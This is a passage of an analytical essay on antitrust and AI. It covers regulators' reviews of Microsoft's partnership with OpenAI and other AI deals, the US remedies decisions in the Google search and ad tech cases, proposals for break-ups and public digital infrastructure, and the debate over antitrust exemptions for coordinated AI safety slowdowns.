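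If Microsoft had controlled OpenAI, it would presumably have learned earlier that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was about to go. But the power to block a decision also counts as decisive influence, and the board reversed Altman's removal within four days. The CMA accepts that he might not have returned without Microsoft's support. However, Microsoft's offer worked because most of OpenAI's staff were ready to leave, and a power that depends on a mass resignation is hard to call lasting. The signatories had a strong case that Microsoft influenced OpenAI, but a weaker one for control. They also couldn't see the contracts, so they ended with 24 questions for the Commission to put to the companies.

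They made an alternative argument that did not depend on Microsoft controlling OpenAI. If the two really were separate companies, the Commission could ask whether their exclusive arrangements broke the EU ban on anti-competitive agreements.

### What the German authority decided

The signatories used a German decision from September 2023 to show that the EU should have acted sooner. They said the Bundeskartellamt found that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence by 2019, but that the investment did not meet Germany's transaction-value threshold. This is broadly correct, but it could easily mislead readers into thinking that the investment was too small.

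The Bundeskartellamt gives different reasons in *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*. The threshold also requires the target to have substantial activities in Germany, and OpenAI had none until 2023, when Microsoft already had its influence. A stronger link between the companies could still have created a new duty to notify, but the Bundeskartellamt could not establish that the link had become stronger, even after the $10 billion investment.

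The signatories left out that last finding, which is awkward for them. They wanted to show that Microsoft's influence had grown into control, but the German authority had examined most of the same relationship and found no sign of growth. However, it did so before the crisis at OpenAI, and said it would have to look again if Microsoft's influence increased. It also stressed that German law, unlike EU law, does not require control, so its finding of influence did little to prove decisive influence.

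### The wider complaint about AI partnerships

In May 2024 several of the same groups wrote to the CMA about three more deals, in Article 19's *CMA's invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024). They cited a CMA report that counted at least 90 partnerships between generative AI companies and Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or Nvidia. The count shows how common these deals are, but not how many give the larger company any influence. The Balanced Economy Project describes itself as a co-signatory in *Civil society submission to the UK's CMA on dangerous AI partnerships*, although the document lists it only as "supporting" and says it did not seek formal status in the inquiries.

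Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an American developer with its own chatbot, is the clearest example of one that looks like a takeover. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff in March 2024, and paid $620 million to license its models. Inflection then moved away from developing models to compete with OpenAI's. Microsoft's stake in the French developer Mistral was only €15 million, but Mistral, which had been known for open models, launched a closed one on the day the deal was announced. The groups also objected to Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, which committed Anthropic to using Amazon's chips as well as its cloud.

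The groups quoted an email from June 2019 in which Microsoft's chief technology officer told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in machine learning. Nadella replied that this was why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. The groups treat the exchange as an admission that Microsoft was using the investment to make up for its own failure to compete. But the investment also gave OpenAI the means to challenge Google, which was well ahead at the time. Three Commission officials, Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori (2024), write in *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* that partnerships can help small developers enter the market by giving them computing power and customers, but can also leave them dependent on the companies that control those inputs.

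For remedies, the groups looked to telecommunications. A 1956 settlement kept the American telephone monopoly AT&T out of computing and made it license more than 7,000 patents free of charge. Research they cited found that patenting in the affected fields rose by 25% over the next five years, compared with similar fields. In Britain, BT had to separate its broadband network, Openreach, and offer rivals the same terms as the rest of BT. The groups thought AI might need similar separation, forced licensing or fair-access rules. These remedies would work best on cloud infrastructure, which resembles a network that rivals have to use. They are harder to apply to a partnership such as Mistral's, which had much less to separate.

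### How the reviews ended

The Commission finished next, after the Bundeskartellamt. *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (Stolton, 2024) reported in April 2024 that the Commission would not open a formal merger investigation. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, confirmed in a June speech (republished by IEU Monitoring, 2024) that Microsoft had not acquired control on a lasting basis. She said the Commission was seeking more information on the exclusivity clauses under its rules on anti-competitive conduct, the alternative the civil society groups had suggested.

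The CMA began examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 but did not announce its decision until 5 March 2025. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* notes that the formal inquiry had opened only a day earlier. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but could not control its commercial policy. It said this did not mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

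Microsoft accepted during the inquiry that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which is normally enough for the CMA to review a deal. But the CMA saw no reason to investigate in 2019, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. In February 2023, when Microsoft sent it a note about the new agreements, the CMA decided that Microsoft had probably had influence since 2019 and that nothing had changed. By the time the CMA opened an inquiry, the deadline for reviewing the original influence had passed, and only a move to full control would have given it jurisdiction.

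According to the law firm Weil, the CMA accepted that Microsoft lacked material influence over Mistral. It decided that it had no jurisdiction over Amazon's investment in Anthropic either. But it treated the Inflection deal as a merger, reviewed its effects and cleared it.

The EU never reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Seven member states asked the Commission to do so, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that national authorities could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves. Bundeskartellamt (2024) found that hiring all of Inflection's staff and licensing its technology amounted to a merger, but again lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did so little business in Germany. In *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI* (2024), Vestager acknowledged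 that valuable start-ups with low turnover often escape EU merger control, and said the Commission was looking for ways to review such deals.

### Critics and regulators after the event

Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has loosened considerably. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. It remained the only host for OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The change allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% and gave up its right of first refusal, while OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. A week later OpenAI agreed to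 buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon.

These events support the regulators' position on control, since a company under Microsoft's control would have struggled to bring in other backers and take so much of its business to Amazon. But the companies changed the terms while the CMA was still investigating, and the CMA relied heavily on those changes. Regulatory scrutiny may have helped to free OpenAI, although OpenAI also needed far more computing power than before, which gave both companies a commercial reason to renegotiate.

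The critics also predicted that the tech giants' money would keep start-ups from threatening them. In January 2024 they wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic might eventually have challenged Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but that this was "not the path we are on". Both companies now compete with Google to build the best models and sell directly to Microsoft's customers. The OECD has recorded a fall in model prices, so the critics' prediction of higher prices has not come true so far either.

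The critics were right about the gap in the law. Two authorities found that Microsoft had gained influence over a future leader in AI, but neither could examine the consequences. A rule based on turnover or local activity will keep missing such deals, because the best time to invest in a start-up is before it has much of either. The critics' complaint about dependence also still applies, though in a different form. OpenAI now relies on several very large companies instead of one, which gives it more room to bargain but does little to spread power over computing.

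### Nvidia and Run:ai

The Commission did review Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software distributes computing jobs among GPUs so that fewer sit idle. Run:ai's revenue was below the EU thresholds, but Italy called in the deal under a national power covering smaller deals and referred it to the Commission, which accepted the case on 31 October 2024, as Tech Monitor reported.

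In Article 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), nine organisations, including the Balanced Economy Project, asked for a full investigation of the merger. They feared that Nvidia would keep Run:ai's software from working with rival chips, or bundle it with Nvidia's own chips and CUDA software. Nvidia had said the software would be open source, but they warned that Nvidia could restrict access later. They also thought a more efficient Nvidia chip would be harder to compete with even if Nvidia did nothing improper. Under a consumer welfare standard, greater efficiency would normally count in the merger's favour, so this objection makes sense only to someone who thinks Nvidia's dominance is itself a harm.

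The Commission approved the purchase without conditions. It agreed that Nvidia probably dominates the market for data centre GPUs, but found that Nvidia would have neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make its chips less compatible with competing software, according to ICTbusiness' *EC Approved Acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*. The objectors weaken their case by mentioning in their footnotes that Intel and AMD were already working with other suppliers of similar software. If those suppliers are good enough, losing Run:ai would not shut rival chipmakers out.

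In *The European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate the acquisition*, the Balanced Economy Project replied that Europe was becoming dependent on a single supplier and that regulators should block more deals or order structural remedies, which change what a company owns, but it did not answer the Commission's point about compatibility. Although Nvidia won approval, it went to court in January 2025 to challenge the Commission's right to review the Run:ai deal, as Weil's *Catch me if you can* reports. National call-in powers are one of the few ways left to bring small AI acquisitions before the Commission, so this challenge matters more for future enforcement than the deal itself.

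### The growth steer in Britain

In each Parliament, the British government sends the CMA a "strategic steer" setting out its priorities. The *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority*, published on 15 May 2025, begins by stating that economic growth is the government's primary mission and asks the CMA to support growth and investment.

The Balanced Economy Project had objected to the draft in March, in *Submission to the Department of Business and Trade*. It argued that the CMA would lose independence if it worried more about how politicians, businesses and the media received its decisions. It also opposed giving international mergers a lower priority, because British customers could be harmed while the CMA waited for other authorities to act. It said that weak enforcement slows long-run growth by letting industries become more concentrated.

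The government says it supports the CMA's independence, and the steer describes competition as a source of innovation and productivity. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, welcomed it as consistent with the authority's own plans. But in January 2025 ministers had replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, so the concern about political pressure had some basis. The government has since consulted on replacing the system of independent in-depth merger reviews and on giving ministers the power to approve CMA guidance. Balanced Economy Project opposes both changes.

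There is little evidence that this pressure influenced the OpenAI decision, although TechRadar reported that some critics linked the two. The Commission had reached a similar conclusion on control nine months earlier, when British ministers were not urging it to promote growth. Such pressure would be more likely to affect decisions where the CMA has discretion, such as whether to open an investigation or accept a company's promises.

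### Action on AI and cloud computing

Both authorities have done more about conduct than about mergers. After a long investigation of cloud computing, the CMA concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well. It recommended using its newer digital markets powers to consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In October it designated Google's search business under the same powers. The designation covers AI-generated answers in search results but not the Gemini chatbot.

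In the EU, the Digital Markets Act applies to AI only where a company builds it into a service that the Commission has already designated, as Vestager explained in her June speech. When Germany placed Microsoft under stricter national rules in September 2024, Bundeskartellamt (2024) noted that the EU rules covered only Windows and LinkedIn among Microsoft's products. They did not cover Azure, the source of most of Microsoft's power over OpenAI. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services too, aiming to finish within about a year. The following month it opened an antitrust case into whether Meta was keeping rival AI providers off WhatsApp.

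The Commission has been more lenient on acquisitions. It cleared Google's $32 billion purchase of the cloud security company Wiz without conditions, despite the objections civil society groups set out in SOMO's *EU sides with Big Tech*. The cloud investigations are a better answer to the complaint about OpenAI. If the Commission designates Azure, Microsoft will have duties towards its cloud customers and rivals whether or not it controls any AI developer, so regulators will not have to determine who controlled OpenAI in November 2023.

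## Google's monopoly and the case for break-ups and public alternatives

In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Meagher discussed the ruling on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. According to the show notes, she explained that governments first used antitrust to stop corporate power from consolidating, and that a later focus on competition and consumer protection let monopolies thrive. The notes also include a comparison between a monopoly and an octopus arm-wrestling itself, which fits Google's advertising business, where Google acts for both the seller and the buyer and runs the market between them. The detailed case for breaking up that business comes from her colleagues and from the US government.

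### How Google's advertising business works

When someone opens a news site, software auctions the advertising space while the page loads. Google owns a leading tool at each stage:

- DFP, an ad server, manages the publisher's space and chooses the winning bid.
- AdX, an exchange, collects bids and takes a cut of each sale.
- AdWords bids on behalf of advertisers.

A Google executive once compared this to Goldman or Citibank owning the New York Stock Exchange. Shaxson and Godfrey, who quote the remark, add that the stock exchange charges pennies per trade, while Google takes about 30%.

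Suppose an advertiser on a rival exchange bids $5 for a space, and an AdWords customer would pay up to $6. In a sealed auction, AdX might have to bid $5.70 to be confident of winning. Under a Google policy called Last Look, AdX could see the $5 bid first and win with $5.01. The publisher would lose 69 cents, even though the ad server is supposed to work for the publisher.

A behavioural remedy, which changes how a company acts, would ban Last Look. Google would still own both tools and gain by favouring its own exchange, so it might find another way to do so. Somebody would also have to check millions of very fast auctions for years. A structural remedy would make Google sell AdX and DFP. An independent owner of the ad server would have no reason to favour one exchange over another. The US Department of Justice (2025) argued that only a sale would "reach the root of the evil", meaning Google's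 common control of all three tools.

A sale would leave one conflict of interest in place, because Google would keep AdWords and could use it to steer advertisers' budgets to its own search pages and YouTube. Some rules on conduct would probably still be necessary.

### When to break up a company

Shaxson and Godfrey think the best candidates for a break-up are companies that grew by buying others or that have a serious conflict of interest. They would usually spare a company that grew through useful innovation, and they say an aircraft manufacturer such as Boeing needs to be large and integrated. They are also wary of dividing natural monopolies such as railways. They would not break up a car company for fitting faulty parts, because that kind of misconduct doesn't come from market power.

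The simplest method is to reverse a merger, as the CMA did in 2021 when it ordered Facebook to sell Giphy, a library of animated images. Legislators can also ban a combination across a whole industry. The US Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking, and Shaxson and Godfrey favour such bans because they avoid long court cases and stop the separated businesses from recombining. They would require technology companies to separate the ownership of data from its storage, and storage from analysis, including AI. This could split Google's user data, cloud business and Gemini models among three different companies if applied fully.

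They cite several precedents for break-ups. In 1911 the US Supreme Court broke Standard Oil into 33 companies. AT&T gave up its local telephone business in the 1980s, and seven regional companies took it over within two years, although the job involved a million employees and 24,000 buildings. Britain's competition authority made the airport operator BAA sell Gatwick, Stansted and Edinburgh, after which costs fell and passenger numbers grew faster. Many of the companies created from Standard Oil and AT&T later merged again, which Shaxson and Godfrey blame on weak enforcement.

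These examples show that large break-ups can work, but the companies involved had parts that were easy to separate. An airport has its own runways and staff, and Standard Oil was already a group of separate companies, whereas Google's products share computers, software and engineers. Shaxson and Godfrey also wrote that proof of monopolisation is enough to trigger structural remedies under US law, but the Google cases have shown that it is not.

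### Two illegal monopolies and no break-up

| | Search | Advertising technology |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Amit Mehta | Leonie Brinkema |
| Illegal conduct | Exclusive deals to make Google the default search engine | Monopolising the markets for ad servers and exchanges, and tying DFP to AdX |
| Sale the government wanted | The Chrome browser, and possibly Android later | AdX and DFP |
| Remedies decision | September 2025 | September 2026 |
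| Main orders | No exclusive deals; rivals get some search data and results | Google's tools must work with rival tools and treat them equally |
| Duration | Six years | Six years |

In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta wrote that he needed clear evidence that Google's illegal deals had caused its dominance before he could order a sale of Chrome. He thought Google's better product also explained much of that dominance. The government's own expert expected a sale to move only about 7% of the market to rivals. Mehta called a sale "incredibly messy and highly risky". Chrome relies heavily on Google's infrastructure, and over 80% of its users live outside the United States.

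"The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote. No witness at the first trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing treated it as central. Mehta's reasons for leaving Chrome with Google had little to do with AI. Google argued that AI had already made search more competitive, but he rejected this because Microsoft had added AI to Bing without gaining market share. AI mainly led him to widen his order, extending the ban on exclusive deals to the Gemini app so that Google cannot do in AI what it did in search. This remedy is modest, but it directly addresses the antimonopoly worry that power in one market will spread to the next.

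Brinkema concluded that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya, a critic of the decision, explains in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026) that Brinkema thought data-sharing and interoperability could achieve the same result as a sale. Brinkema gave little weight to evidence that Google had replaced old abusive policies with new ones. She also faulted the government for lacking a committed buyer, although interested companies had testified that they would need to examine the business before committing. Digiday reported that she had pointed out at trial that an obvious buyer such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review. Antimonopoly campaigners need an answer to this, because a forced sale to another giant would do little to disperse power.

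AI counted more directly in Google's favour here. Brinkema wrote that AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web, though she accepted that it had made less progress there than in search. An unpredictable market does make a sale riskier, especially since appeals could delay it for years, but a forecast of disruption is a weak reason to leave a proven monopoly intact. Mehta had found that AI had not yet fundamentally changed even the search market.

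The Department of Justice (2026) still called the result a "significant victory". AdX must now send live bids to rival ad servers, and DFP must work with Prebid, an open-source auction system. Montoya accepts that these changes are real, but notes that Brinkema rejected almost all the protections against retaliation and exempted the tool Google offers to its largest advertisers. The government had wanted the order to last 15 years.

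US enforcers have failed in all three of their attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. But the search case is not over. Google appealed in January 2026, and its head of regulatory affairs, Mulholland, cited competition from "well-funded start-ups" in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026). The government appealed too, and in July it asked the appeals court to make Mehta consider harsher remedies, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026).

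In Europe, the Commission fined Google's parent company €890 million ($1.04 billion) in July 2026 for favouring Google's own services in search results and restricting app developers from telling users about cheaper offers, according to Law360's *Google Fined €890M By EU For Restricting Competition*. Shaxson and Godfrey put Google's revenue at $280 billion a year in 2024, and at that rate the fine equals less than a day and a half of revenue. The Commission has been tougher on advertising technology. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and took the preliminary view that only selling part of the business would end the conflict of interest, as Constantin reported in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (2026). An American judge has just called that remedy unrealistic.

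### The plan in *Beyond Big Tech*

Breaking up Google might only make room for another large company. *Beyond Big Tech*, the white paper that lists Meagher among its contributors, therefore combines two "pillars". One is to break open the dominant companies, and the other is to build alternatives to them. Its six recommendations to governments are:

1. Break up dominant technology companies and block more of their mergers.
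2. Make them interoperable, so that users can move between services.
3. Tax them more, including through digital services taxes.
4. Invest in public digital infrastructure based on open-source software.
5. Use government purchasing to support open alternatives.
6. Enforce human rights safeguards and accountable governance, including over the public systems.

Public digital infrastructure means computing, software and data systems that governments fund for public purposes and that are run transparently. The white paper applies the idea to AI and questions whether bigger models are always better. Large models favour companies that already have the data, computing power, staff and money, and those companies also own many of the apps through which people use AI. Public-interest AI would therefore change which systems get built as well as who owns them. Governments would pay for shared infrastructure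 that businesses, charities and public bodies could build on.

Westby and his contributors want open and participatory governance, and rules to stop public subsidies from ending up with Big Tech. They don't want power "simply transferred to the state". Shaxson and Godfrey similarly warn that proposals to nationalise Amazon, Google and Facebook could strengthen an autocratic government.

Suppose a national health service wants an AI model to draft letters to patients. Under these principles, it might pay for an open model designed for that task, publish the contract and test results, and insist that the model run on more than one company's cloud. If the supplier raised its prices, the health service could move the model to another supplier. It could also require a board of patients, nurses and doctors to approve any new use of medical records. This resembles Meagher's proposal to put drivers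 on Uber's board, because the people a system affects would help control it.

But the recommendations leave open who would choose such a board and whether ministers could overrule it. If they could, the state would keep the power that the safeguards are supposed to limit, but if they couldn't, an unelected body would control public money and might block something voters want. An elected parliament could set the board's powers and require ministers to publish their reasons for overruling it, but someone would still need the authority to make the final decision.

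The cost is also unclear. The white paper recommends "significant investment", but its recommendations give no figure. It cites Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, who wants funding on the scale of spending on roads and railways. A public programme that matched 1% of the investment forecast for the five largest US technology companies in 2026 would need $6.6 billion a year. Higher taxes on Big Tech could pay for this at first, but they would raise less if break-ups then reduced the companies' profits.

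### Whether AI needs scale

Much of the public money might also go to the large companies that supply chips and computing power. Governments could build their own data centres, but that would take years. It would also conflict with the moratorium that the Balanced Economy Project wants on large new data centres, unless public projects were exempt.

The cost of training is a smaller obstacle. Goldstein and Salib estimate that a leading model costs $1 billion to train, which a large government or a group of smaller ones could afford, and specialised models cost much less. Serving hundreds of millions of users is far more expensive, and developers have to keep replacing their models to stay competitive. A public programme would therefore do better to focus on health, education or public administration than to build a rival to ChatGPT.

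Scale is a weaker objection to breaking up Google. Selling AdX and DFP would leave Google with all its AI chips, though it would lose some of the income that pays for them. Separating Gemini from Google's cloud business would be riskier, because engineers can design chips, data centres and models to work well together. But OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers while renting most of their computing power, so a model developer doesn't have to own a cloud. It does need reliable access to one, so fair-access rules would be essential after a separation.

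Shaxson and Godfrey go further and say most dominant companies have already exhausted their economies of scale. That may be true of online advertising, but it is doubtful for AI, where the largest companies are still increasing their spending rapidly. Some of that spending may be waste, as the Balanced Economy Project believes, but the project would have to show this for AI specifically.

### More rivals and the safety race

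Another objection is that more competition could make AI less safe. Suppose two developers both think a new model needs three months of safety testing. If one releases its model immediately, the other may lose customers by waiting, so both have a reason to test less. With ten developers, it is even harder for all of them to wait. Meagher uses the same logic in her argument about unsafe garment factories, but she does not appear to have said how it applies to AI safety.

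In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and sought a US antitrust waiver that would let developers coordinate it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would slow down too (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

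Competition lawyers have good reason to be suspicious, because rivals that agree to delay their products are limiting supply, as a cartel does. Each company would save the cost of the next model and could keep charging for the current one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep challengers out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

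The companies may not need a broad exemption. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) weighed whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share test methods or warn one another about security flaws. A coordinated slowdown, however, would require them to agree on when to release new models, which is much closer to a cartel.

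Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that the EU's antitrust chief took the opposite view to the companies, saying that competition reduces AI risk, and also raised the need to regulate them. The sensible arguments for this view mostly concern dependence on a few companies and the abuse of power. With more competition, customers can leave a developer with a poor safety record, a fault in one model will affect fewer hospitals and banks, and smaller companies find it harder to resist regulators. These arguments don't help much if the danger is that developers are racing to build a system that none of them can control.

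A law that required every developer to pass the same safety tests would reduce the conflict. No developer could gain an advantage by skipping the tests, and the companies would not have to agree among themselves. Such a law fits the antimonopoly programme well, because Shaxson and Godfrey warn that the pieces of a broken-up company may compete by polluting more, and *Beyond Big Tech* calls for regulation of new companies as well as old ones. The remaining difficulties are practical. Regulators would have more companies to inspect, and a national law would not bind developers abroad.

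Selling Google's advertising tools would not create another developer of advanced AI, so the safety objection barely applies to that sale. The objection applies much more to the white paper's support for open-source technology. Once a developer publishes a model for download, nobody can recall it, even if a dangerous flaw appears later. For a tool that drafts hospital letters, the risk is small and the public benefits a lot from being able to inspect and copy it. A government that wanted public control of the most capable models might have to keep them closed, and would then need some other way to let the public check how officials use them.
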